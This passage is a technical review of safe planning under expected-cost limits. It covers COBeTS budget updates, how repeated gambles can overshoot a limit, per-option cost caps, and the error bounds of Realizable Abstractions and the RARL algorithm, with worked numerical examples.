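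- An option is locally feasible if Q_C(b, o) ≤ z.
- It is one-step globally feasible if G + γ^t Q_C(b, o) ≤ d.
- A policy is globally feasible if its expected cost from the initial belief, V_C(b₀), is at most d.

Proposition 2 in the paper states that a locally feasible option with budget z = (d − G)/γ^t ≥ 0 is one-step globally feasible. This follows from multiplying the local feasibility inequality by γ^t and adding G. Proposition 3 states that COBeTS is globally feasible if all its options are locally feasible for the budgets it assigns.

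At the first choice, nothing has happened yet, so G = 0 and z = d, and local feasibility means Q_C(b₀, o) ≤ d. Q_C covers the whole run, as the infinite sum in the proof of Proposition 2 confirms, so Q_C(b₀, o) equals V_C(b₀) for the option that the policy starts with. Proposition 3 is true, but its assumption about the first option is already global feasibility, so the proposition doesn't need the assumptions about later options.

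Jamgochian and colleagues informally describe a locally feasible option as one that satisfies its budget "while it is in control". This condition is weaker: C_o(b) ≤ z, where C_o is the cost of the option alone. A designer is also more likely to check it, because a controller can be tested by itself, whereas Q_C depends on every later choice.

### A gamble that the budget keeps allowing

Suppose the cost limit is 1, there is no discounting, and the robot has an option that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expected cost is 1, which fits the budget. If the option costs 2, the budget drops to zero and the robot has to stop. If it costs 0, the budget is still 1 and the robot may run the option again.

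The second round takes place half the time and has an expected cost of 1, so two rounds cost 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 in expectation. With up to n rounds, the total is 2 unless every round is lucky, so the expected total is

2(1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

This is 1.75 for three rounds and approaches 2, twice the limit.

The excess is larger when losses are rarer but more severe. If the option costs M with probability 1/M and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is still 1, but the expected total over n rounds is M(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ), which approaches M as n grows. For M = 100, the expected total after 100 rounds is about 63. Because M can be arbitrarily large, no fixed safety margin covers every such case.

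Discounting reduces the excess but does not remove it. If γ is 0.95 and each round of the original gamble lasts 4 steps, with any cost incurred on the first step, the expected total approaches 1/(1 − 0.815/2) = 1.69.

This happens because the robot gets its expected cost of 1 back after a lucky round but cannot recover the 1 it overspent after an unlucky one. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) states the principle for tree search in general, that a 50/50 gamble that costs C if lost adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost, whatever its outcome. The budget-splitting rule from the evacuation problem also rejects the gamble, since 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 exceeds the starting budget.

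COBeTS searches over full cost-to-go, but this does not solve the problem. A perfect planner could plan to gamble once and then stop, at an expected cost of exactly 1. After a lucky round, it would replan with a budget of 1 and make the same decision. Every plan would meet its budget, but after each lucky round the robot would gamble again instead of stopping as planned. Local feasibility is formally defined for the policy the robot actually follows, including all future replanning, and the search cannot directly calculate that.

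### Deducting the expected cost

The remedy is to deduct the option's expected cost C_o instead of its realised cost, and to choose only options with C_o ≤ z:

z ← (z − C_o)/γ^τ.

A short proof shows why this works.

1. The budget never falls below zero. Discounted to the start of the run, the deductions therefore add up to at most d in every run.
2. When the manager chooses an option at time t, the option's expected discounted cost, given everything observed so far, is γ^t C_o. This is exactly the deduction.
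3. The expected total cost therefore equals the expected total of the deductions, which is at most d.

In the example, the first gamble reduces the budget from 1 to 0 whether the robot wins or loses, and the expected total is 1. With a limit of 3, the robot could gamble three times.

The proof requires that the manager always has an option within the remaining budget. Since the rule does not account for where an option ends, it can leave too little budget for a bad outcome, such as the locked door in the burning building. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar avoid this by using the reserves described for that problem, a method they call soft budget-tracking. They prove that deducting realised cost is sound when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, but that the guarantee fails in stochastic problems. Soft budget-tracking meets the limit in both cases, although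 in stochastic problems it may exclude some policies that would also meet it. In a small gridworld, it matched the optimum when moves were reliable and earned slightly less reward than the optimum when they were not.

CC-POMCP, the older algorithm from which COBeTS inherits its multiplier search, came close to the same remedy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. They reject an earlier rule that deducts the cost expected from the start of the run, because it requires the probability of every possible history. They propose instead setting the next budget to the cost-to-go that the current plan predicts for the belief the robot reaches. If the plan is to gamble once and stop, the predicted further cost is 0, so the next budget would be 0.

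This depends on accurate predictions. CC-POMCP, the algorithm published by Lee and colleagues, uses a simpler update. It deducts the action's average cost, adjusts for randomised choices and gives every observation the same budget. Kurečka and colleagues call this update unsound and warn that it can break the cost limit even when the search tree contains a safe policy. Their own algorithm estimates the best reward for each level of cost at every node of the tree, and its budget update accounts for the risk in each random outcome.

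Deducting realised cost is correct when the limit applies to each run separately. In *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), a robot has to reach its destination before it uses up its travel budget, and each leg has a random cost. A robot that has used 6 of its 10 units has 4 left, regardless of what it expected to use. The limit also applies to each run in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which trains AI agents to work within an allowance of turns, tokens or calls to outside software. After each turn, the system deducts what the agent used and writes the remainder into the text the agent sees.

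### Deductions based on beliefs

COBeTS deducts the expected cost under the robot's belief, not the cost the robot incurs. This prevents the simplest version of the gamble. If the option is a single action and the robot has no advance information about the outcome, COBeTS deducts 1 whatever the outcome, and the budget drops to zero.

The gamble works again if the robot learns something partway through the option. Suppose the option is to walk up to a floor and cross it, and the floor is wet half the time. Crossing costs 2 if the floor is wet and nothing if it is dry. The robot sees the floor before it crosses, so by then its belief is certain and the deduction is 2 or 0. If there is a new floor each time, the expected total again approaches 2.

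A less reliable sensor gives a smaller excess. If it is right 80% of the time, the deduction is 1.6 after a "wet" reading and 0.4 after a "dry" one. A dry reading leaves a budget of 0.6, enough for another crossing with costs 0.6 times as large. With this possible second crossing, the expected total cost is 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3. If the robot keeps scaling its options to fit the remaining budget, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. For a sensor that is right with probability q, the total approaches 1/(1.5 − q), which rises from the original budget of 1 for a useless sensor to 2 for a perfect one.

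COBeTS could fix this by deducting the whole option's expected cost under the belief in which the option started. Alternatively, it could keep its step-by-step deductions and check the budget before every action, but it would sometimes have to end an option early.

### What interrupting an option can rescue

Jamgochian and colleagues suggest monitoring the robot and ending an option when a violation is imminent. This works for the wet floor. Once the robot sees that the floor is wet, the next action has an expected cost of 2, which exceeds the budget of 1, so the robot turns back. If it refuses every action whose expected cost exceeds the remaining budget, the deductions add up to at most d in every run, and the expected total cost is at most d by the same argument as before.

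There has to be an alternative within the budget, though. Suppose the robot can see the floor only from a steep ramp, and going back up the ramp costs 1.5. With a budget of 1, it can neither cross nor turn back without overspending. *Beyond Hard Constraints* calls such states unrecoverable, and Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe search can lead to them. The manager has to reserve the cost of getting out before it starts the option.

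Interruption also changes the option that the manager is choosing. If the search simulates every crossing to its end but the monitor stops half of them, the estimated costs, rewards and durations will be wrong. To correct them, the search would have to simulate the monitor too, with the remaining budget as part of the state.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, deduct costs from the budget as COBeTS does, but they require the expected cost of the remaining policy to fit the remaining budget after every possible history, not just when an option ends. At the start of the run, this requirement is the original limit. Applying it later in the run prevents what they call "stochastic self-destruction".

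Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover that chooses between two tunnels under an expected cost limit of 5. Driving over rocks costs 10, and tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. A reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time raises the expected cost of tunnel A to 8 or lowers it to 2. A rover that always takes tunnel A meets the limit on average, since (8 + 2)/2 = 5, so the standard formulation lets it enter tunnel A even after the sensor reports rocks and even though tunnel B is clear. Ho and colleagues rule this out. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise argues that limiting average cost at the root of the search tree is not enough for safety.

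Replanning alone did not prevent such behaviour in their experiments. They compared a standard solver with a version that replans at every step using the updated budget, and counted the runs in which the budget fell below zero. In a larger tunnel problem, replanning reduced the share of these runs from 50% to 31%. In a small rock-sampling problem, it raised the share from 51% to 78%, and the average reward fell from 10.4 to 1.7. Ho and colleagues' algorithm produced no such runs on any of the six problems. A limit on expected cost can still hold when some runs end with a negative budget, so these figures measure a stricter kind of safety than COBeTS guarantees.

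### Experiments with COBeTS

Jamgochian and colleagues tested COBeTS on four simulated problems. In LightDark, a robot on a line starts near position 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and has to stop near 0. It can learn its position by moving to a lit area around 10, but each step above 12 incurs a cost of 1. A first move of +10 would put it above 12 half the time, far too often for a cost limit of 0.1. The options include going straight to the goal and approaching the light with varying degrees of caution.

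The task in Spillpoint is to inject carbon dioxide into rock of uncertain shape without causing a leak. In the two Roomba problems, a robot vacuum has to work out where it is and reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area, using a bump sensor in one problem and a laser range sensor (lidar) in the other.

The comparison was with two planners that search over single actions, CPFT-DPW and CPOMCPOW, both from *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022). Rewards and costs are discounted averages:

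| Problem | Runs | Cost limit | COBeTS: reward, cost | CPFT-DPW: reward, cost | CPOMCPOW: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 100 | 0.1 | 68.6, 0.027 | 5.9, 0.000 | −9.2, 0.032 |
| Spillpoint | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.40, 0.000 | 1.50, 0.000 | 1.51, 10⁻⁵ |
| Bumper Roomba | 50 | 0.1 | 5.73, 0.038 | −4.76, 0.036 | −3.76, 0.000 |
| Lidar Roomba | 50 | 0.1 | 5.23, 0.020 | −4.57, 0.000 | −4.55, 0.000 |

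COBeTS earned the highest reward on every problem, and its average cost was always within the limit. In the Roomba problems, the other planners could not search deep enough to find the goal, so they wandered and accumulated time penalties.

The evidence is strong for reward but weaker for cost. For Bumper Roomba, the paper reports a cost of 0.038 ± 0.038 for COBeTS. If the second number is the standard error, one run with a cost of about 1.9 and 49 runs with no cost would produce this result. A policy with a true expected cost of exactly 0.1, all from rare losses of that size, would have at most one such run in 50 about a quarter of the time.

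Jamgochian and colleagues also tested whether COBeTS stays within the limit when it has little time to search. They restricted LightDark to three options, all feasible from the initial belief, and varied the number of simulations per choice from about 10 to 1,000, with 50 runs at each setting. COBeTS stayed within the limit at every setting and earned a high reward even with few simulations, while CPFT-DPW met the limit only with many.

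This shows the value of safe options more than the value of renewing the budget. With three cautious options, even a poor choice is likely to be safe. A LightDark run should also need little more than one trip to the light and one to the goal, so the robot has few chances to take another risk after a lucky result. A harder test would include many risky options in succession and reveal the outcome of each before the next choice.

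The options also contain expert knowledge that the other planners lacked, such as how to approach the light safely. To test the search itself, Jamgochian and colleagues added more options to LightDark, including random sequences of three actions. COBeTS still found good plans with far more options than the problem's seven actions. This shows that COBeTS can plan well when some options are useless, but not that it could do so without the good ones.

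### A separate multiplier for each history

COBeTS uses one multiplier λ to weight cost throughout the search tree. Some of the same researchers later found that this can make the planner miss the best plan (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*). In their example, an agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The best plan is to listen first and then open a door. Listening requires a high λ, but opening a door afterwards requires a lower one. With a single low λ, the agent opened a door immediately.

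They therefore give each history in the tree its own multiplier and its own remaining budget. The budget update deducts an action's average cost over the simulations, so a lucky outcome does not restore the budget within the search. Their method searches over single actions, not options. The table shows the share of runs that exceeded the limit:

| Problem | Runs | One multiplier: reward, share over limit | Separate multipliers: reward, share over limit |
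|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 100 | −4.83, 59% | −16.17, 27% |
| LightDark | 100 | 30.31, 10% | 28.00, 2% |
| Spillpoint | 10 | 3.90, 80% | 3.93, 90% |

In LightDark, the change made the robot much safer with little loss of reward. In Tiger, the average cost with one multiplier was already within the limit (0.66 against 0.9), so, judged by expected cost, the agent gave up reward for safety it did not need. Spillpoint had a limit of zero, for which one high multiplier is enough everywhere, and the results there differed by a single run. Stocco and colleagues note that separate multipliers may take longer to converge, and that their method still cannot guarantee safety if the search stops early.

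## Realizable Abstractions and constraints set on each option

Hong and Williams divide the limit among branches before the run, and Jamgochian and colleagues recompute the budget from what the robot has spent so far. It is simpler to give every option the same fixed cap. Suppose every option has an expected discounted cost of at most b from every state where it can start, and lasts at least m steps. Counting from zero, the manager's kth option starts no earlier than step km, so it adds at most bγ^(km) to the expected total. Summing over all options gives

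V_C ≤ b(1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + …) = b/(1 − γ^m).

With a cap of b = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 2.7 if every option lasts at least 4 steps, and 10 if options can end after one step. To meet a limit d, the designer sets b = d(1 − γ^m), where m is the minimum number of steps per option. The manager doesn't need cost information, and its policy can change during training, because the bound holds for any sequence of options that stay within the cap.

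*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) proves the corresponding bound for reward, with m replaced by a number D such that γ^D equals the largest exit discount of any option. The paper calls D a minimum expected duration, but it is not a mean. For the earlier option that lasts 1 or 19 steps with equal probability, D is 6.25 steps when γ = 0.9, although the mean is 10. With a cost of 1, using D gives the exact total of 2.07, while using the shortest duration gives a safe but very loose bound of 10.

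The fixed cap is also loose when the costliest option is not the shortest. If a 4-step option is free and a 10-step option costs 0.857, the bound is 0.857/0.185 = 4.62. But the worst the manager can do is repeat the 10-step option, at a total cost of 0.857/0.401 = 2.14. A cap that grows with duration removes this slack:

C_o(s) ≤ d(1 − Σ_s' P_o(s'|s)).

This is the budget-splitting rule from the evacuation problem, with the same budget d in every state, so the proof given there applies. Under a limit of 1, a 4-step option can incur a cost of at most 0.185, and a 10-step option at most 0.401.

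If the limit is on the undiscounted cost of an episode, the bound is b times the expected number of options, which the manager controls. With b = 0.5, a manager that reaches the goal in 10 options has an expected cost of at most 5. If it learns to use 30 shorter options instead, the bound rises to 15, even though every option stays within its cap. A time limit on the episode and a minimum duration for each option together limit the number of options. An episode of 1,000 steps can contain at most 250 options of 4 steps or more, so a cost limit of 25 requires b = 0.1. However, a worker that must continue for 4 steps may be slower to react to a hazard.

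### Caps that hold only on average

The bound requires the cap to hold from every start state. Suppose an option costs 0.1 from state A and 2 from state B, and training starts it from A 90% of the time. Its average cost is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29, below a cap of 0.5. If the manager then always starts the option from B, and each run lasts 4 steps and ends back in B, the discounted total is 2/0.185 = 10.8, four times the supposed bound of 2.7. The average stays within the cap only if B accounts for at most 21% of starts.

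An average can be enough if it is weighted by the deployed manager's own discounted start frequencies, the x(s, o) of the linear programme, which give early starts more weight. A run that starts the option once from B and then nine times from A has the same 90/10 mix as training, but with 4-step options its discounted cost is 2.37, while the average of 0.29 would give 1.36.

The same issue arises with probabilities of success. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) prove in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* that if every subtask succeeds with at least its required probability from every entry state, the whole task succeeds at least as often as the high-level model predicts. In their experiments, they estimate each probability from 300 runs with randomly sampled entry states, and they acknowledge that this only roughly estimates the worst case.

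### Regions, entries and exits

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) studies when options that satisfy only local constraints combine into a near-optimal policy. The constraints are on reward and where an option exits, not on a safety cost.

Realizable Abstractions divide the states into regions. An option starts when the robot enters a region and ends when it leaves. The manager plans in a small abstract model whose states are these regions. For each abstract action, the model specifies how much reward the robot collects in the region and how likely it is to move to each neighbouring region.

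The current region alone gives too little information about the robot's position. In the paper's example, a grid has three regions, and the robot can pass between the second and the third only through the first. The time it takes to cross the first region to the third depends on where the robot entered. The abstract model therefore includes the previous region as well as the current one. Cipollone and colleagues call this a second-order MDP. They leave out older regions because those give much less information about the entry point and would make the model cumbersome.

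Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) also find in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the planner needs this memory. In their example, which door a robot must use to leave a room depends on how it came in, because some routes across the room lead to a bad state. They average each room policy's value over its entry states, which is safe in their model because the direction of entry alone determines the distribution of those states. But in the setting of Cipollone and colleagues, the previous option can also influence where along the border the robot arrives.

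A region's entry states are the states in it that the robot can reach in one step from the previous region. Its exit states are the states outside it that the robot can reach in one step from inside. An option's exit weight for a neighbouring region is the exit model P_o summed over that region's states.

The abstract model represents time spent in a region as abstract steps in which the robot stays there. Suppose an option always takes two steps to leave, so its exit weight is γ² = 0.9025. To match this discount with the same discount factor, the robot in the abstract model must leave with probability γ/(1 + γ) = 0.487 at each step. Its mean stay is then 2.05 steps, slightly longer than the actual two.

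An option realises an abstract action if, from every entry state, it meets two conditions:

- The reward it collects in the region is at most a small tolerance below the amount the model specifies.
- Its exit weight for each neighbouring region is at most a small tolerance below the specified weight.

Cipollone and colleagues multiply both shortfalls by 1 − γ and call the tolerances α and β.

Some maps make this impossible. In the paper's second grid, the robot can enter a region at two distant points, 11 and 21 steps from the exit. At γ = 0.95, the exit weights are 0.57 and 0.34, respectively. With a specified weight of 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.09, the option satisfies the constraint from the nearer point but not from the farther one, and remembering the previous region does not help. The designer would have to redraw the regions or lower the specified weight.

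The numbers in this example leave out the factor 1 − γ that appears in the formal definition. With that factor, no exit weight could exceed 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.09 would accept any option. Useful values of β are therefore much smaller than the example suggests.

### Learning an option as its own CMDP

Each option is the solution of a separate CMDP, confined to one region and its exits. The worker maximises the reward it collects in the region, subject to a lower limit on its exit weight for each neighbouring region. To measure an exit weight, the learner adds an auxiliary reward of 1 on arrival in the corresponding neighbour and 0 everywhere else. The expected discounted auxiliary reward equals the exit weight, so a standard CMDP algorithm can handle the lower limits.

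Suppose the required weight is 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51. From the nearer entry point, the worker can leave in 11 steps and must leave within 13, since 0.95¹³ = 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ = 0.488. It can use the two spare steps to collect more reward on a detour. Without the exit constraint, a worker that found a steady source of reward might never leave.

Cipollone and colleagues also write this problem as a linear programme. The multipliers on the exit constraints act as bonuses the worker receives for reaching each neighbouring region. If a designer knew the right bonuses, they write, ordinary reinforcement learning could find the option. Knowing the bonuses may not be enough if the best option has to randomise, because several policies can then tie, as with the delivery robot at the critical value of its multiplier, and some violate the constraint.

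For learning, the paper relaxes the definition and requires the constraints to hold only on average over some distribution of entry states. In the second grid, if 80% of entries are at the nearer point, the average exit weight is 0.523. This is 0.077 below the specified 0.6, so the option passes. If another option later changes and the robot always arrives at the farther point, the shortfall becomes 0.26. The paper notes that its error bound still holds if the average uses the distribution that the full set of options produces. For a discounted total, that distribution has to give early entries more weight, as in the example with states A and B.

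### How errors add up

Let N be the number of regions and γ̄ the abstract model's discount factor, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 in the paper states that if every option realises its abstract action, the composed policy's value is below the value the manager predicts by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + βN/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)).

The first term comes from reward. An option's reward can fall short by up to α/(1 − γ) in each region, and the discounted number of regions the robot visits is at most 1/(1 − γ). The second term comes from the exit weights, each of which can be too low by β/(1 − γ), and reaching a region is worth at most 1/(1 − γ̄).

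This bound compares the policy only with the manager's prediction, so a model that specified no reward and no exits would satisfy it trivially. Showing that the policy is nearly optimal also requires the model to be optimistic. For every option, some abstract action must specify, from every entry state, at least as much reward as the option yields and at least as large an exit weight for each neighbour. Cipollone and colleagues call such a model admissible. With an admissible model, the best abstract plan gives a composed policy within the same bound of the true optimum. This result requires no global constraint on the options.

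The bound can be large even when α and β are small. With three regions, γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.9 and α = β = 0.001, it is 0.4 + 12 = 12.4, while no policy can have a value above 20. The 12 comes from the exits, although a β of 0.001 means an error of only 0.02 in each exit weight.

Longer options would tighten the bound. The proof assumes only that each option lasts at least one step. If every option lasts at least m steps, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) becomes 1/(1 − γ^m) by the same argument. For m = 4, that lowers the factor from 20 to 5.4 and the bound from 12.4 to 3.3.

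Option duration also limits how far the manager can shorten its planning horizon. Proposition 7 in the paper implies that if any option leaves a region in exactly m steps, an admissible model needs γ̄ ≥ γ^m. If the shortest stay is 4 steps, γ̄ must be at least 0.815. If any option leaves in one step, γ̄ must be at least γ. The same bound applies if any option earns the maximum reward at every step, so the horizon can shrink only if rewards are also sparse.

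### The RARL algorithm

Cipollone and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm, RARL (Realizable Abstractions RL). It takes the regions and an abstract model as input, and it can run the real environment only in simulation.

1. Find the best plan in the abstract model.
2. On entering a region, look up the option for the planned action and the previous region. If there is one, run it.
3. If there is none, let a CMDP learner for that case control the robot until it leaves the region.
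4. When the learner has found a good enough option, store it permanently.
5. If the option's reward is well below what the abstract model specifies, lower the model's reward and plan again.

The initial rewards may be far too high. This helps exploration, because the manager keeps trying actions that look good until a learner shows how much reward they actually yield. However, RARL corrects only the rewards, so the regions stay fixed and the model's exit weights must be achievable from the start.

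With A abstract actions, there are at most N²A cases to learn. Let f be the number of episodes that the CMDP learner needs for one of them. Theorem 8 in the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, RARL's policy is within the earlier bound plus 3ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum in all but at most

(2N²A/ε) (N²f + log(2N²A/δ))

episodes. For three regions, four actions, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and f = 1,000, this is about 65 million episodes. It is a worst-case figure, and regions with the same structure can share data and options. The paper consists of proofs and reports no experiments, so it is hard to tell how many episodes RARL would need in practice.

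The theorem also assumes that stored options remain valid when new ones change where the robot enters a region. Cipollone and colleagues call this a "marginal issue" and do not address it further. The issue arises only because the algorithm averages over entry states, but the second grid shows that it can matter. RARL learns each option once and does not revisit it.

### What a cost limit would need

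The paper does not extend its theorem to a safety cost. The extension below is a new derivation along the same lines.

The abstract model would need a predicted cost C̃ for each abstract action, and each option would need an upper limit on its own cost C_o(s) from every entry state. That would still not be enough, because the paper's exit constraints are only lower limits. This is harmless for reward because rewards are never negative, so leaving sooner, or sometimes leaving into an extra region, cannot make the future value lower than the manager predicted. However, such exits can make the future cost higher than predicted.

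Suppose the manager picks an action with an exit weight of 0.6 to the north and 0 to the south, and the tolerance is again 0.09. The cost-to-go is 1 from the north and 10 from the south, so the manager predicts a later cost of 0.6. The worker finds an option that leaves north after 11 steps in 90% of runs and south after 2 steps in the other 10%. Its weight for the north is 0.9 × 0.569 = 0.512, which satisfies the constraint. But its later cost is 0.512 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9025 × 10 = 1.41, more than twice the prediction. An admissible model doesn't prevent this, because the abstract action that covers the worker's option need not be the one the manager chose.

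The exit weights therefore need upper limits too. Let P̃ be the specified weights, and require from every entry state that

C_o(s) ≤ C̃ + κ and P_o(region j | s) ≤ P̃(region j) + ξ for every neighbour j.

Suppose each region has at most n neighbours, and the manager's predicted cost-to-go is at most K everywhere. Let E be the largest amount by which the true cost-to-go exceeds the prediction. One option adds at most κ from its own cost and nξK from its exits, and any error in later regions carries over with a weight of at most γ^m. So E ≤ κ + nξK + γ^m E, which gives

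E ≤ (κ + nξK)/(1 − γ^m).

With κ = 0.02, ξ = 0.01, n = 2, K = 5, m = 4 and γ = 0.95, the error is at most 0.12/0.185 = 0.65, so under a limit of 5, the manager would have to find a plan with a predicted cost of at most 4.35. The manager therefore still has to enforce a global limit, but it does so in the abstract model, by solving a small constrained problem for which it may have to randomise.

Upper and lower limits on the same exit can conflict when entry points are far apart. In the second grid, a worker could give both entries the same exit weight only by waiting ten steps at the nearer one. Keeping a separate set of exit weights for cost, each at least as large as the true weight from every entry state, would be less wasteful. If the predicted option costs are also upper limits, the manager's predicted costs satisfy the budget-splitting rule. The manager's predictions are then safe without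 the correction E, provided the weights out of each region add up to less than 1.

Using existing CMDP learners also requires care in converting costs to rewards, because the paper writes every constraint as a lower limit on an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. A cost c between 0 and 1 can become a reward of 1 − c per step, as long as every step after the exit also gives a reward of 1. The total is then 1/(1 − γ) − C_o(s) however long the option lasts. Without the reward after the exit, a worker could satisfy the limit by staying in the region longer, even while its cost rose.

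Stored options would need retesting whenever the entry distribution changed, unless their limits held from every entry state. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the finished policy. The paper assumes CMDP learners that it calls "PAC-Safe", meaning that the option they return nearly satisfies its constraints. This property does not restrict what the learners do during learning, so any of RARL's exploratory episodes could exceed the cost limit.
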